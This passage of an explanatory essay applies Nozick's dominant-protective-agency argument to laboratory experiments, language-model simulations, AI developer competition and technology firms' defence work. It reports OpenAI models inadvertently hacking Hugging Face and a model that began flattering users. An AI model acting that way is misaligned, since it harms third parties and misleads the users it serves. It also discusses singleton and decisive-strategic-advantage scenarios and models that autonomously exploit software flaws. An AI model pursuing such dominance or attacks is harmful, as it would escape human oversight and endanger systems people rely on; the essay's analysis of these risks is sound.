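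Talking did not always bring peace. In a third session without groups, all but one of the students wanted a truce. The holdout rarely spoke and never agreed, and the others could not make peace without him. Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson had run a similar experiment in 2008 without chat. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in efficiency between the eight sessions of that experiment and their own six sessions without groups.

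Session 5 provides a point in favour of protective agencies. A truce among individuals can fail because one person rejects it, but the five allies in this session could protect themselves from their holdout without his consent. However, the session was the least efficient of those with groups, and most of the loss came from fighting before the group had formed.

### Protectors competing for producers

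Rogers and colleagues tested something closer to a market for protection. They ran ten sessions of twelve students. In each session, the four winners of a counting game became protectors and the other eight students became producers. Every five seconds, a protector could invest 2 cents in a producer, who then produced 10 cents. A protector could also capture producers and take part of their output, but using force wasted much of it. He could take at most 4 cents this way, which left the producer with 0.9 cents. A free producer decided how much to hand over and could leave at any time, so both sides could gain from a voluntary deal.

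Protectors could fire cannonballs at each other for 24 cents a shot. A hit released all the target's producers, but if the target had paid for a shield, each producer had only a 50% chance of being released. The shooter could then try to attract or capture the released producers.

In five sessions, each protector had room for three producers, which made twelve places for eight producers. In the other five, each had room for only one, so half the producers had to go without protection.

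| | Room for three producers each | Room for one producer each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output free producers handed over in the second half | 37% | 72% |
| Cannonballs fired per session | About 27 | Fewer than 2 |
| Share of time protectors kept shields up | 37% | 2% |
| Share of time producers worked as captives | 32% | 9% |
| Share of possible earnings achieved | 72% | 91% |
| Average earnings per student | $15.19 | $9.21 |

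The effect on prices is what Rothbard and Friedman would expect. Producers who could easily find another protector kept nearly two thirds of what they made. When places with protectors were scarce, a producer who asked to keep 40% instead of 30% was soon replaced. One captive persuaded a rival protector to fire on his captor. The captor's shield held, but the captive then used the threat of another rescue to bargain for better pay.

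The fighting is harder to reconcile with their view that competition would make war unprofitable. Competition for clients caused it, because a protector with an empty place could gain from releasing someone else's producer. Fighting and shields used up 12% of possible earnings when protectors had spare room, and forced seizures wasted another 13%. Protectors spent no less on violence in the second half of these sessions than in the first. Students still earned more on average than in the peaceful version, mainly because all eight producers could work.

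Rogers and colleagues also looked for the kind of cartel Cowen had predicted. Protectors could chat in private and could have used their cannons to punish anyone who undercut an agreed price, but they never discussed setting one. In the second half of the sessions with spare room, the four protectors together collected an average of 27.5 cents every five seconds, although they could have taken 32 cents by force alone.

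This is evidence that four armed competitors do not automatically fix prices, but it is a weak test of Cowen's argument because these protectors had no shared arbitration from which to exclude a cheat. They also had little incentive to punish one, because the punisher paid for the cannonball, while any protector with an empty place could pick up the released producers.

The experiment also could not have produced a dominant agency, because a protector could hold at most three of the eight producers, and having more of them did not make his cannon more effective.

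### A guardian who could not steal

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested what a government would add. Ten students chose in each of 30 rounds whether to be producers or predators. Producers divided their time between production and defence, and the average division determined what everyone earned. The ratio of a predator's income to a producer's was 3.4 divided by the ratio of defence time to production time. If producers spent 70% of their time on defence on average, a predator earned about 46% more than a producer. If they spent 80%, a predator earned 15% less.

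Producers as a group could therefore end predation by spending a little more time on defence. But each producer had only a small effect on the average, so each was tempted to leave the extra defence to the others. Duffy and Kim's model predicted that seven of the ten students would become predators and that producers would spend 70% of their time on defence.

In the last ten rounds of the three sessions without a government, slightly more than seven students on average were predators, and producers spent 56% of their time on defence. In one session, which did much worse than the others, producers spent only 29% of their time on defence in those rounds, and twice during the session all ten students chose to be predators, so there was nothing to steal.

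In three other sessions, an eleventh student, the guardian, set the defence level for all producers. Each guardian settled on 80% within about ten rounds. In the last ten rounds, an average of 0.6 of the ten students chose predation. All three guardians sometimes tried 70%, hoping people would stay honest, and between four and eight students immediately became predators.

According to the model, each student would earn $1.20 a round with a guardian and about 54 cents on average without one. If nobody had stolen and nobody had needed to guard anything, each would have earned $6, five times as much as with a guardian.

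The guardians had no opportunity to abuse their position. Duffy and Kim chose them at random and paid them the same as a producer, so they could gain only by making producers better off. The ruler in Konrad and Skaperdas's model also improves protection, but he keeps the gain. The experiment gives a good reason to want a trustworthy protector, but no evidence that competition among protectors would supply one.

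### Language models in a state of nature

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the students with language models. It simulated nine people, each controlled by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Each person started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day each could farm, propose a trade, rob someone or give something away, though nobody ever gave anything away. The victim of a robbery could resist or give in. Anyone who gave in permanently became the robber's subordinate. The robber could take the subordinate's food or land at will, and was supposed to protect him from others.

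In all four runs with the standard settings, everyone ended up under a single ruler, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs, including some with other settings, robberies fell from 39% of all actions before there was a ruler to 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74%, and offers to trade from 13% to 23%.

Dai and colleagues compare this with Hobbes's account of people submitting to an absolute sovereign, but their rules largely produced the outcome. A subordinate could not leave, and if his superior gave in to someone else, he came under that person too. Each submission therefore reduced the number of independent people by one, and the number could never rise. Eight submissions were enough to leave one ruler, which would take about 20 days if someone gave in every two or three days.

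Part of the peace also came from the rules, which barred subordinates from resisting their superior. The fall in resisted robberies, from 31% of actions to 1%, therefore does not show that subordinates were content. The model's instructions also said that each person wanted peace and stability.

The simulated people could still refuse to submit, and sometimes they did. When Dai and colleagues let them remember only the latest event, they were slower to learn that they usually lost, and they took much longer to reach a single ruler or never reached one. When the researchers restricted the language model to its most likely responses, the simulated people did nothing but rob and resist. Because the result depends so much on the model's settings, it is a poor guide to what real people would do.

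A more recent simulation varied *m*, the decisiveness of fighting. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *MASS*, describe a system in which language models design social simulations, run them and write papers about the results. In one demonstration, simulated people without a state divided resources through conflict and cooperation. Leaders began to appear when *m* was roughly 0.8 and became a stable part of the society when it was close to 1. The share of resources spent on conflict then fell from about 23% to less than 10%.

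This is close to the value of *m* at which rivalry breaks down in Hirshleifer's model. But Liu and Xiong judged the simulation's accuracy partly by how well it reproduced an existing theory of how states form, so its agreement with that theory is not independent evidence. The agreement is also imperfect, because the theory predicted that people without a state would spend 30% to 45% of their resources on conflict, while those in the simulation spent 23%.

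### Could people switch to a stronger protector?

Nozick's declining spiral requires clients who can move to the winning agency, strengthen it by joining, and pay it fees. None of the designs with clear rules let participants do all three.

| Experiment or simulation | Could people change protector? | Did more followers make a protector stronger? | Did followers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Yes, but they had to leave first and wait for an invitation | Yes | No |
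| Rogers and colleagues | Yes, unless they were captives | No | Yes |
| Duffy and Kim | No, there was one guardian or none | No | No |
| Dai and colleagues | No, submission was permanent | No, only the two fighters' own strength counted | Yes, whatever the superior took |

A better test would combine the shared strength of Smith and colleagues' groups with the fees and free movement in Rogers and colleagues' market. It would also let new protectors enter. The players in all these games were fixed from the start, whereas Rothbard and Friedman relied on newcomers to keep established agencies honest.

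More players would also improve the tests. When one student leaves a group of three, the group may lose a third of its strength, so he has to consider how leaving will affect the others, while a client of a large agency can ignore his effect on the rest. A small group can also avoid an unwanted monopoly more easily, because one persuasive student can reach everybody, though it is more vulnerable to a single holdout.

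The laboratory was not quite anarchy either. Students could lose only a few dollars, and the experimenters guaranteed that nobody could steal units held in defence. Smith et al. and Rogers et al. also forbade threats in the chat, although some students made them anyway. Protective agencies depend on threats to deter attackers and to bargain with each other.

Smith and colleagues' experiment would be especially worth repeating with more decisive fighting. They kept *m* at 1, where three allies with a combined 30 attack units have a 75% chance of beating a loner with 10 in defence. At *m* = 2 the allies' chance would be 90%, and loners would have much more reason to look for a group. Duffy and Kim describe a 1998 experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith that did vary how decisive fighting was, but it put students in pairs, so neither had anyone else to join. The students produced less when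 fighting was more decisive, and under some settings the poorer student in a pair narrowed the gap with the richer one.

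## Whether competition among AI developers drifts toward one winner

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. Its customers resemble the clients in Nozick's declining spiral because they can switch to another developer, and the fees they pay a developer help fund its next model. But Nozick's argument is weaker for AI developers, because a model can be useful without defeating another model, and the states developers work under would stop them from fighting each other. However, Nozick did not consider that a developer's current model might help it build a better one before its rivals catch up, which would make a single winner more likely.

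### Whether the second-best model loses its value

A protective agency with fifty guards is nearly useless against one with five hundred, but an AI model that translates a contract correctly is just as useful after a better one appears. Suppose the best model completes 90 of every 100 routine jobs, the second-best completes 85, and each job is worth $10. A customer who stays with the second-best model loses $50 on every hundred jobs, and a discount of 50 cents a job would keep him. His loss is still $50 if everyone else leaves, whereas in the hundred-client example the gain from switching grew as the larger agency did.

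When a model's users compete directly, its value to them depends on the models their rivals use. If two investment firms are looking for the same underpriced share, the one with the faster model may take the whole profit. Opposing lawyers also compete directly, as do people who attack and defend computer networks, so firms that supply security are a separate case. Such users have a strong reason to buy the best model, though neither side gains an advantage if both buy it.

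Most customers also do not have to choose a single developer. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, points out that models differ in ways that matter to their users. Some people find Anthropic's Claude less irritating than OpenAI's ChatGPT. One model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and a customer can pay for both. A client could hardly hire two protective agencies that were about to fight each other. Switching developers may become harder as firms hand whole processes to one developer's models, because a replacement would have to learn those processes again. But that would help whichever developer a firm already used, which might not be the strongest one.

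### Whether more customers make a developer stronger

Nozick's winning agency grows stronger with each client. Among AI developers, the nearest equivalent is an argument about costs. As Goldstein and Salib recount, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning may be a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a developer serves more people. Formally, an industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can produce a quantity *Q* more cheaply than two firms that divide it into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂:

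*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite a guess that OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train. They put the company's yearly cost of answering questions at perhaps $5 billion and its expected 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion.

These figures do not quite support the essay's title. One firm could serve that market for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them, so a single firm would still be cheaper. But the market's revenue could cover the duplicated training. After the cost of answering questions, $8 billion is left, enough for eight firms to train a $1 billion model each and break even, provided that competition does not push prices down. If staying at the frontier cost each firm $4 billion a year, the same market would support only two. Goldstein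 and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, and they attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth. But a developer that must keep up this spending to stay at the frontier has a fixed cost much larger than one training run.

Narechania also thought that a developer with more users would get more data, which would improve its model and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib doubt this, because developers now improve their models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Engineers have to build the problems and the virtual environments, and customers' conversations contribute little. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models began to flatter people.

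Other kinds of data still matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Anyone could download these collections, so they helped followers as much as leaders. A developer that made better data in private could keep the benefit, and could use customers' fees to pay for making the data. So customers probably make a developer stronger, but mainly through their money, which investors can also provide.

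### How quickly followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that followers stay close behind the leaders. By their account, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI work at the frontier, but other developers release open-weight models that would have been among the best in the world six months earlier. Anyone can download and run these models. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a clearly better model, V3, for just over $5 million.

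Critics say DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. V3 appeared about 21 months after GPT-4, by which time matching a $100 million model should have cost about $16 million. So either DeepSeek did much better than the trend or its figure omits substantial costs. Because the comparison covers nearly two years, it is better evidence that old capabilities become cheap than that followers are only six months behind.

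Followers also do well because capability rises slowly with computing power. Doubling a model's performance takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computing, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power may be only a little behind. The leader can charge a high price only for what followers cannot yet do. According to Goldstein and Salib, the price of OpenAI's best public model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million units of input text in about eight months of 2025, even though the newer model was better. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that the first company to build a line would not keep its monopoly for long.

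Goldstein and Salib's argument covers only the market for models. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find the first two the most concentrated. A few firms dominate the production of advanced chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib agree that these two markets are more concentrated than the one for models, and do not predict how they will develop. A supplier that could refuse chips or computing power to a developer might have more power over it than any rival developer has, much as Cowen's network of agencies could ruin a member by expelling it.

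### Who leads, and for how long

The lead has changed hands repeatedly. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist because it had plenty of money, enormous computing power and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models. Two startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, then overtook it. Goldstein and Salib count four developers that plausibly had the world's best model at some point in the two or three years before they wrote.

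In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 and still active in late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined how the lead changed hands on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That put OpenAI in the lead. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began using the same technique a year later than OpenAI. If so, a technique that doubled the speed of progress gave OpenAI a lead of only about a year.

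More recent figures could point the other way. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it goes through the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. An advance of this size might give one developer a lead that rivals could not close.

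gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that much of the jump was OpenAI catching up with where it should have been. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once.

Loss also measures only part of a lead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices don't show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. But OpenAI measured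 loss on its own code, and the two curves would show who was ahead only if both companies tested their models on the same text.

AI developers behave as if rivals could learn a lot from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the company's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. He published them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. A company with an unassailable lead would have less reason to worry about such disclosures.

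### When a six-month lead shrinks, lasts or grows

All this could change if AI did enough of the research. Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead of a follower, and measure capability in months of progress at today's pace. Each developer gains 12 months of progress a year from ordinary work. It also gains a fraction *s* of its current capability each year, because its current models help to build the next ones. The follower closes a fraction *c* of the gap each year by copying. The ordinary work cancels out, and after *t* years the lead is

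6 × *e*^((*s* − *c*)*t*)

If *c* is 0.3, the lead develops like this:

| How strongly capability speeds up progress (*s*) | Lead after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.3 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.4 | 6.6 months | 8.1 months | 9.9 months |
| 0.8 | 9.9 months | 26.9 months | 73.1 months |

Using AI to speed up AI research moves competition toward one winner only if the speed-up outweighs copying by rivals. If the difference between the two is small, the result changes slowly.

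The table measures the lead in work rather than calendar time. If nobody copied, the follower would reach the leader's present level exactly six months later, however large *s* was, because both would follow the same path. But if progress became ten times as fast, those six months would contain as much progress as five years do now. A developer's six-month lead could therefore become far more valuable without getting any longer.

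A leader's advantage also depends on who can use the best research tools. If the leader sells its coding models to everyone, both developers may speed up at the same time. At double speed, a follower six months' work behind could reach the leader's current position in three months. A leader that wants to stay ahead therefore has a reason to keep its best models to itself, though it would lose the income from selling them.

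In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a much fuller model of two rival economies. The leader can also gain by using AI more widely and by investing its extra income in hardware. Across 4,000 simulations, the equivalent of *s* − *c* ranged from −0.3 to 0.5 a year. In about half of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96% of those, a lead in technology reinforced itself directly.

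These shares are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew each value uniformly at random from its range, so five-eighths of the simulations assumed from the outset that a technological lead reinforces itself. The top of the range is also partly a guess. Sytsma started with software progress of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale and assumed that automated research would make it four times as fast, which adds 4.2. He then assumed that half of this gain would improve the quality of technology and that a quarter of that half would survive copying, which gives about 0.5. If only a twentieth survived, the figure would be about 0.1, as in the third row of the table.

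In the route closest to Nozick's, wider use of a model makes it better, and a better model attracts more use. Sytsma shows that this loop can enlarge a lead even if rivals copy quickly. If leads in technology and use would each fade by a fifth a year when left alone, the overall lead grows once the effect of use on technology multiplied by the effect of technology on use exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. But hardware shortages soon limited growth in use, and only two simulations reached a hundredfold gap through this loop alone. Another 80 did so because the leader spent its extra income on more hardware. In these simulations, winning customers is rarely enough to produce a runaway winner unless the profits buy something that rivals cannot get.

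A follower's chance of recovering also depends on what drives the lead. Sytsma let followers respond strongly once the leader's income had reached five times theirs, by restricting the leader's research and hardware. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where advances in technology did not speed up further advances, but in only 12% of cases where they did.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

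The size of *s* is therefore the main unknown. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

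Research can speed up without each improvement making the next one easier to find. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gave models only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. This suggests part of the speed-up came from a new training method rather than from AI improving itself.

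In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers the further objection that many improvements to AI software work well only with a lot of computing power. In his invented example, one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Some apparent software progress would then come from having more chips, and software progress could not keep accelerating on its own. Davidson thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, but says they would have to publish more data to settle the question. If the effect is larger than he thinks, it would also hurt followers, because a rival with few chips would gain little from copying a technique that works only on a large scale.

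### Outgrowing everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It would be Nozick's dominant agency with the whole world as its territory. Bostrom thought a project could create a singleton if it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination.

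Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether one country could become dominant without any fighting. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do all the work people do. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size. When the larger reaches 120, the smaller has reached 60, and the larger one's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 67%. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller has reached 100, and the larger one's share is 86%.

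Trade weakens this argument. If everyone else traded with each other, a leader with a quarter of the world economy would face a larger bloc, so it would first need more than half of world output. Copying is a more serious problem, because customers can take products apart, spies can steal designs, and rivals can train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to. Companies within the leading country would also compete to sell their technology abroad. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

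In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter objected that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if a leader were progressing 100 times as fast as usual, ideas would not leak out 100 times as fast. In the example above, this means that *s* could rise while *c* stayed the same. The objection is good against relying on spies, but weaker if followers can use AI to do the copying.

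For a single company, Forethought thinks the same outcome is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's computing power. Then, before a rival caught up, it would have to build more factories, machines and robots than the rest of the world owns. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months, while everyone else has $400 trillion. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion. But Forethought estimated about one doubling a year for the period just after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion, less than 0.5% of everyone else's total. According to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has already improved very rapidly by then.

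### Dominance without force

Even a company that sold 90% of the world's AI would not be a dominant protective agency. It could raise its prices or refuse to serve a customer, but the state would stop it from forcing anyone to pay, punishing a rival for training a model, or enforcing its own judgment in a dispute. Sytsma says that the decisive economic advantage he describes does not give the leader the power to compel others.

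A company can also have power without a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each, and none of them can set prices. Together they would still do about 6% of all the work in the world, and a government that depended on one of them might find it very hard to refuse its demands, a problem that market shares would not reveal.

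A developer would come closest to Nozick's agency if its lead in AI became a lead in weapons, or in breaking into and defending computer systems, before anyone could copy it. The state it operates in would have strong reason to intervene before that happened. Forethought expects a government to resist a company building industrial strength that it could turn into military power. States ended or took over most of the historical markets for protection, and a government that took over a leading developer would gain its lead.

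Rivals may attack a leader before it can use its advantage. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that if one side believes another will soon have an AI able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack while it still can, even if the belief is false. A weaker protective agency that expects to lose later has the same reason to fight early, but here some of the parties have nuclear weapons. Foresight Institute would rather have many AI systems that keep one another in check, each too weak to dominate the others. This arrangement would fail if one system became strong enough to defeat all the others combined, so it depends on weaker systems continuing to catch up.

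## Technology firms as protectors of states and societies

Technology firms already do some of a protective agency's work, such as watching for attacks, repairing weaknesses and keeping armies connected. In October 2026, a change to one company's satellite service forced Ukrainian troops to cancel combat missions. But a protective agency also punishes attackers and judges disputes, and in Nozick's account it has no state above it.

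### What the firms do, and on whose authority

Microsoft's work for Ukraine is probably the best-known case of a firm defending a state. By the company's own account, *Defending Ukraine* (2022), its analysts spotted malware attacking Ukrainian computers hours before Russian forces invaded in February 2022. They warned the government and updated Microsoft's security software to block the malware. Microsoft also helped ministries move their data to computers abroad, which Ukrainian law had forbidden until a week before the invasion.

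Microsoft did not break into the attackers' computers. American law generally forbids firms to do that, even to someone who has just broken into theirs. When Microsoft wanted to take over seven web domains that Russian military hackers were using against Ukraine in April 2022, it first asked an American court for permission.

| Task of a protective agency | What technology firms do | Who authorises it |
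|---|---|---|
| Detect threats | Look for malware and for flaws in software | Their customers |
| Defend | Repair flaws, move data, keep troops connected | Their customers, including governments |
| Retaliate | Take over attackers' web domains | Courts |
| Judge disputes | Decide whether a customer has broken the terms of service | The firm, though customers can sue |
| Exclude offenders | Close accounts and block equipment | The firm, sometimes at a government's request |

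Nozick's agency gains its monopoly by deciding who may punish its clients. Technology firms mostly leave punishment to states, and their discretion is mainly over whom they serve and on what terms.

### Who decides when Starlink works

Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. Musk switched it on in Ukraine in 2022 after an appeal from the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Later that year, Ukraine asked for coverage near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and wrote afterwards that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

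It was much less clear in October 2026. By then Ukraine's forces relied on Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armies. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that new limits, imposed overnight and without warning, cut off terminals that moved too fast. Some drones lost their connection for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour. Flying more slowly kept them connected but made them easier to shoot down. The limits also threatened the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against fast Russian attack drones.

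Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Administration officials replied that the government did not control SpaceX and had ordered nothing. Banco and Slattery (2026) then reported for Reuters, in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, that the order to limit Ukraine's service had come from inside the White House. According to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), Reuters relied on two US officials and one Western official. A senior official denied that President Trump had asked for the limits, and the White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction".

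Ukraine regained full use of the service by 24 October (CBS News, *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*). The limits returned three weeks later, and senators demanded to know who had ordered them (Bellini 2026, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*).

If Reuters' sources are right, a government used a private protector to pressure one of the protector's clients. Washington was reportedly pressing Kyiv at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Nozick expected clients to leave an agency that let them down, but Ukraine had built its drone operations around Starlink. Musk had pledged in March 2025 never to disconnect Ukraine from Starlink, but the pledge did not rule out a speed limit, so it did little to help drone pilots.

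Paying did not guarantee the service either. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, reported that American allies were unhappy about the outage and quoted the complaint that "we naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it".

### Early access for chosen defenders

AI developers protect people mainly by finding software flaws before attackers do, but attackers can use the same ability. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it showed that the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic therefore did not put the model on general sale. In April 2026, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free use. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

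According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. The company planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

Nozick's agencies protect whoever pays, whereas an AI developer chooses who gets the best tools first. How much this choice affects everyone else depends on where the flaws are. If a chosen partner repairs a flaw in an operating system, the repair reaches every hospital and school that installs the update, though none of them had access to the model. If a bank uses the model to repair its own payment software, only the bank and its customers are safer, and attackers may try a bank that did not have access.

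The developers also make the tools that attackers might use. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Signatories to a letter sent the following month expected AI to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, as companies keep building models that are good at both attack and defence (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By Tilly's test, AI developers are partly racketeers, because they help create the danger they protect people from.

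The two companies' best defence is that somebody else would build such models anyway. The flaws also existed before any model found them, so it is better for defenders to learn of them first. This is a good reason to search for flaws, but a much weaker reason for selling the most dangerous abilities to everyone, which is presumably why both companies restrict them.

### Does one client's protection endanger another?

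In Nozick's market, each client who joins the stronger agency makes the weaker agency's clients less safe. Computer security could work similarly if attackers who meet a good defence go elsewhere.

Suppose 100 companies each suffer an attack every two years on average, and each attack costs the victim $10,000. A perfect defence then goes on sale. A company that does not buy it loses $5,000 a year at first, but the loss it could avoid changes as others buy:

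| What happens to prevented attacks | Yearly value of buying if 20 companies are protected | If 80 are protected |
|---|---|---|
| All of them move to unprotected companies | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| One in five moves | $5,250 | $9,000 |
| None moves | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| None moves, and every ten prevented discourage one more | $4,875 | $3,000 |

If every prevented attack moves to an unprotected company, the last 20 unprotected companies out of 100 face five times as many attacks as they did at the start, which gives them a strong reason to buy protection. But if prevented attacks discourage attackers in general, those companies have less reason to buy it.

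Even the worst case does not lead to a dominant agency by Nozick's route. It pushes companies to buy good defence, but it doesn't matter to them whether their neighbours buy the same one. A small security firm's product still works even if a larger firm has more clients, because the two firms never have to defeat each other. Everyone could end up protected while dozens of suppliers continue to compete.

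Size may also help a security firm like Microsoft because a company with more customers sees more attacks and can learn from them. But when customers all rely on one firm, its mistakes can harm all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

The evidence on whether attacks move elsewhere is better for car theft than for computer crime, because people usually report a stolen car, while companies often keep quiet about a break-in. In a 1998 paper, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had it, so theft fell generally, and the owners who paid for the device received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro's 2013 study looked at Mexico, where thieves could know which new Ford models carried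 LoJack. Thefts of those models fell by about half, but some moved to states where the device was not in use.

A repair to shared software is more like the hidden transmitter, since it can remove an opportunity for attack everywhere, but it protects only people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack exploited it on computers that lacked the update, including many in British hospitals. A published repair can also show attackers what to look for, and AI will probably shorten the time they need to work it out. This puts people who are slow to update in danger, whichever company protects them.

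### A weakness that everyone shares

Early in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which could affect people all over the world. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and a small code change cannot fix them.

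The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The government's newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics. The remedy is to switch to them.

Anthropic had been much more open in July about improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Those attacks threatened no system in use, so publishing the details was safe. The December findings concern systems that people rely on now, and anyone who learned the method might use it before people had switched to other systems.

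Anyone can adopt the public standards, and one bank's switch does not make another bank's messages easier to read. In that respect, this protection is not relative in Nozick's sense. But organizations are switching on different schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up immediately. An earlier presidential order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

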